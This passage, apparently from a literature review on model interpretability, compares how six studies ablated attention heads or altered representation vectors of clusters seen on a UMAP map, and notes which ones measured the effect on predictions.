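None of the six studies changed the vectors of a group found on the map and then measured the effect on the model's predictions. Lin came closest to measuring this effect, but removed attention heads instead of altering the groups' vectors. Zhao altered the vectors but did not run the model on them. Jiang did both, but for quantities chosen in advance and without a UMAP map. Jiang's procedure would work for an apparent cluster once its members and a suitable comparison group are known.
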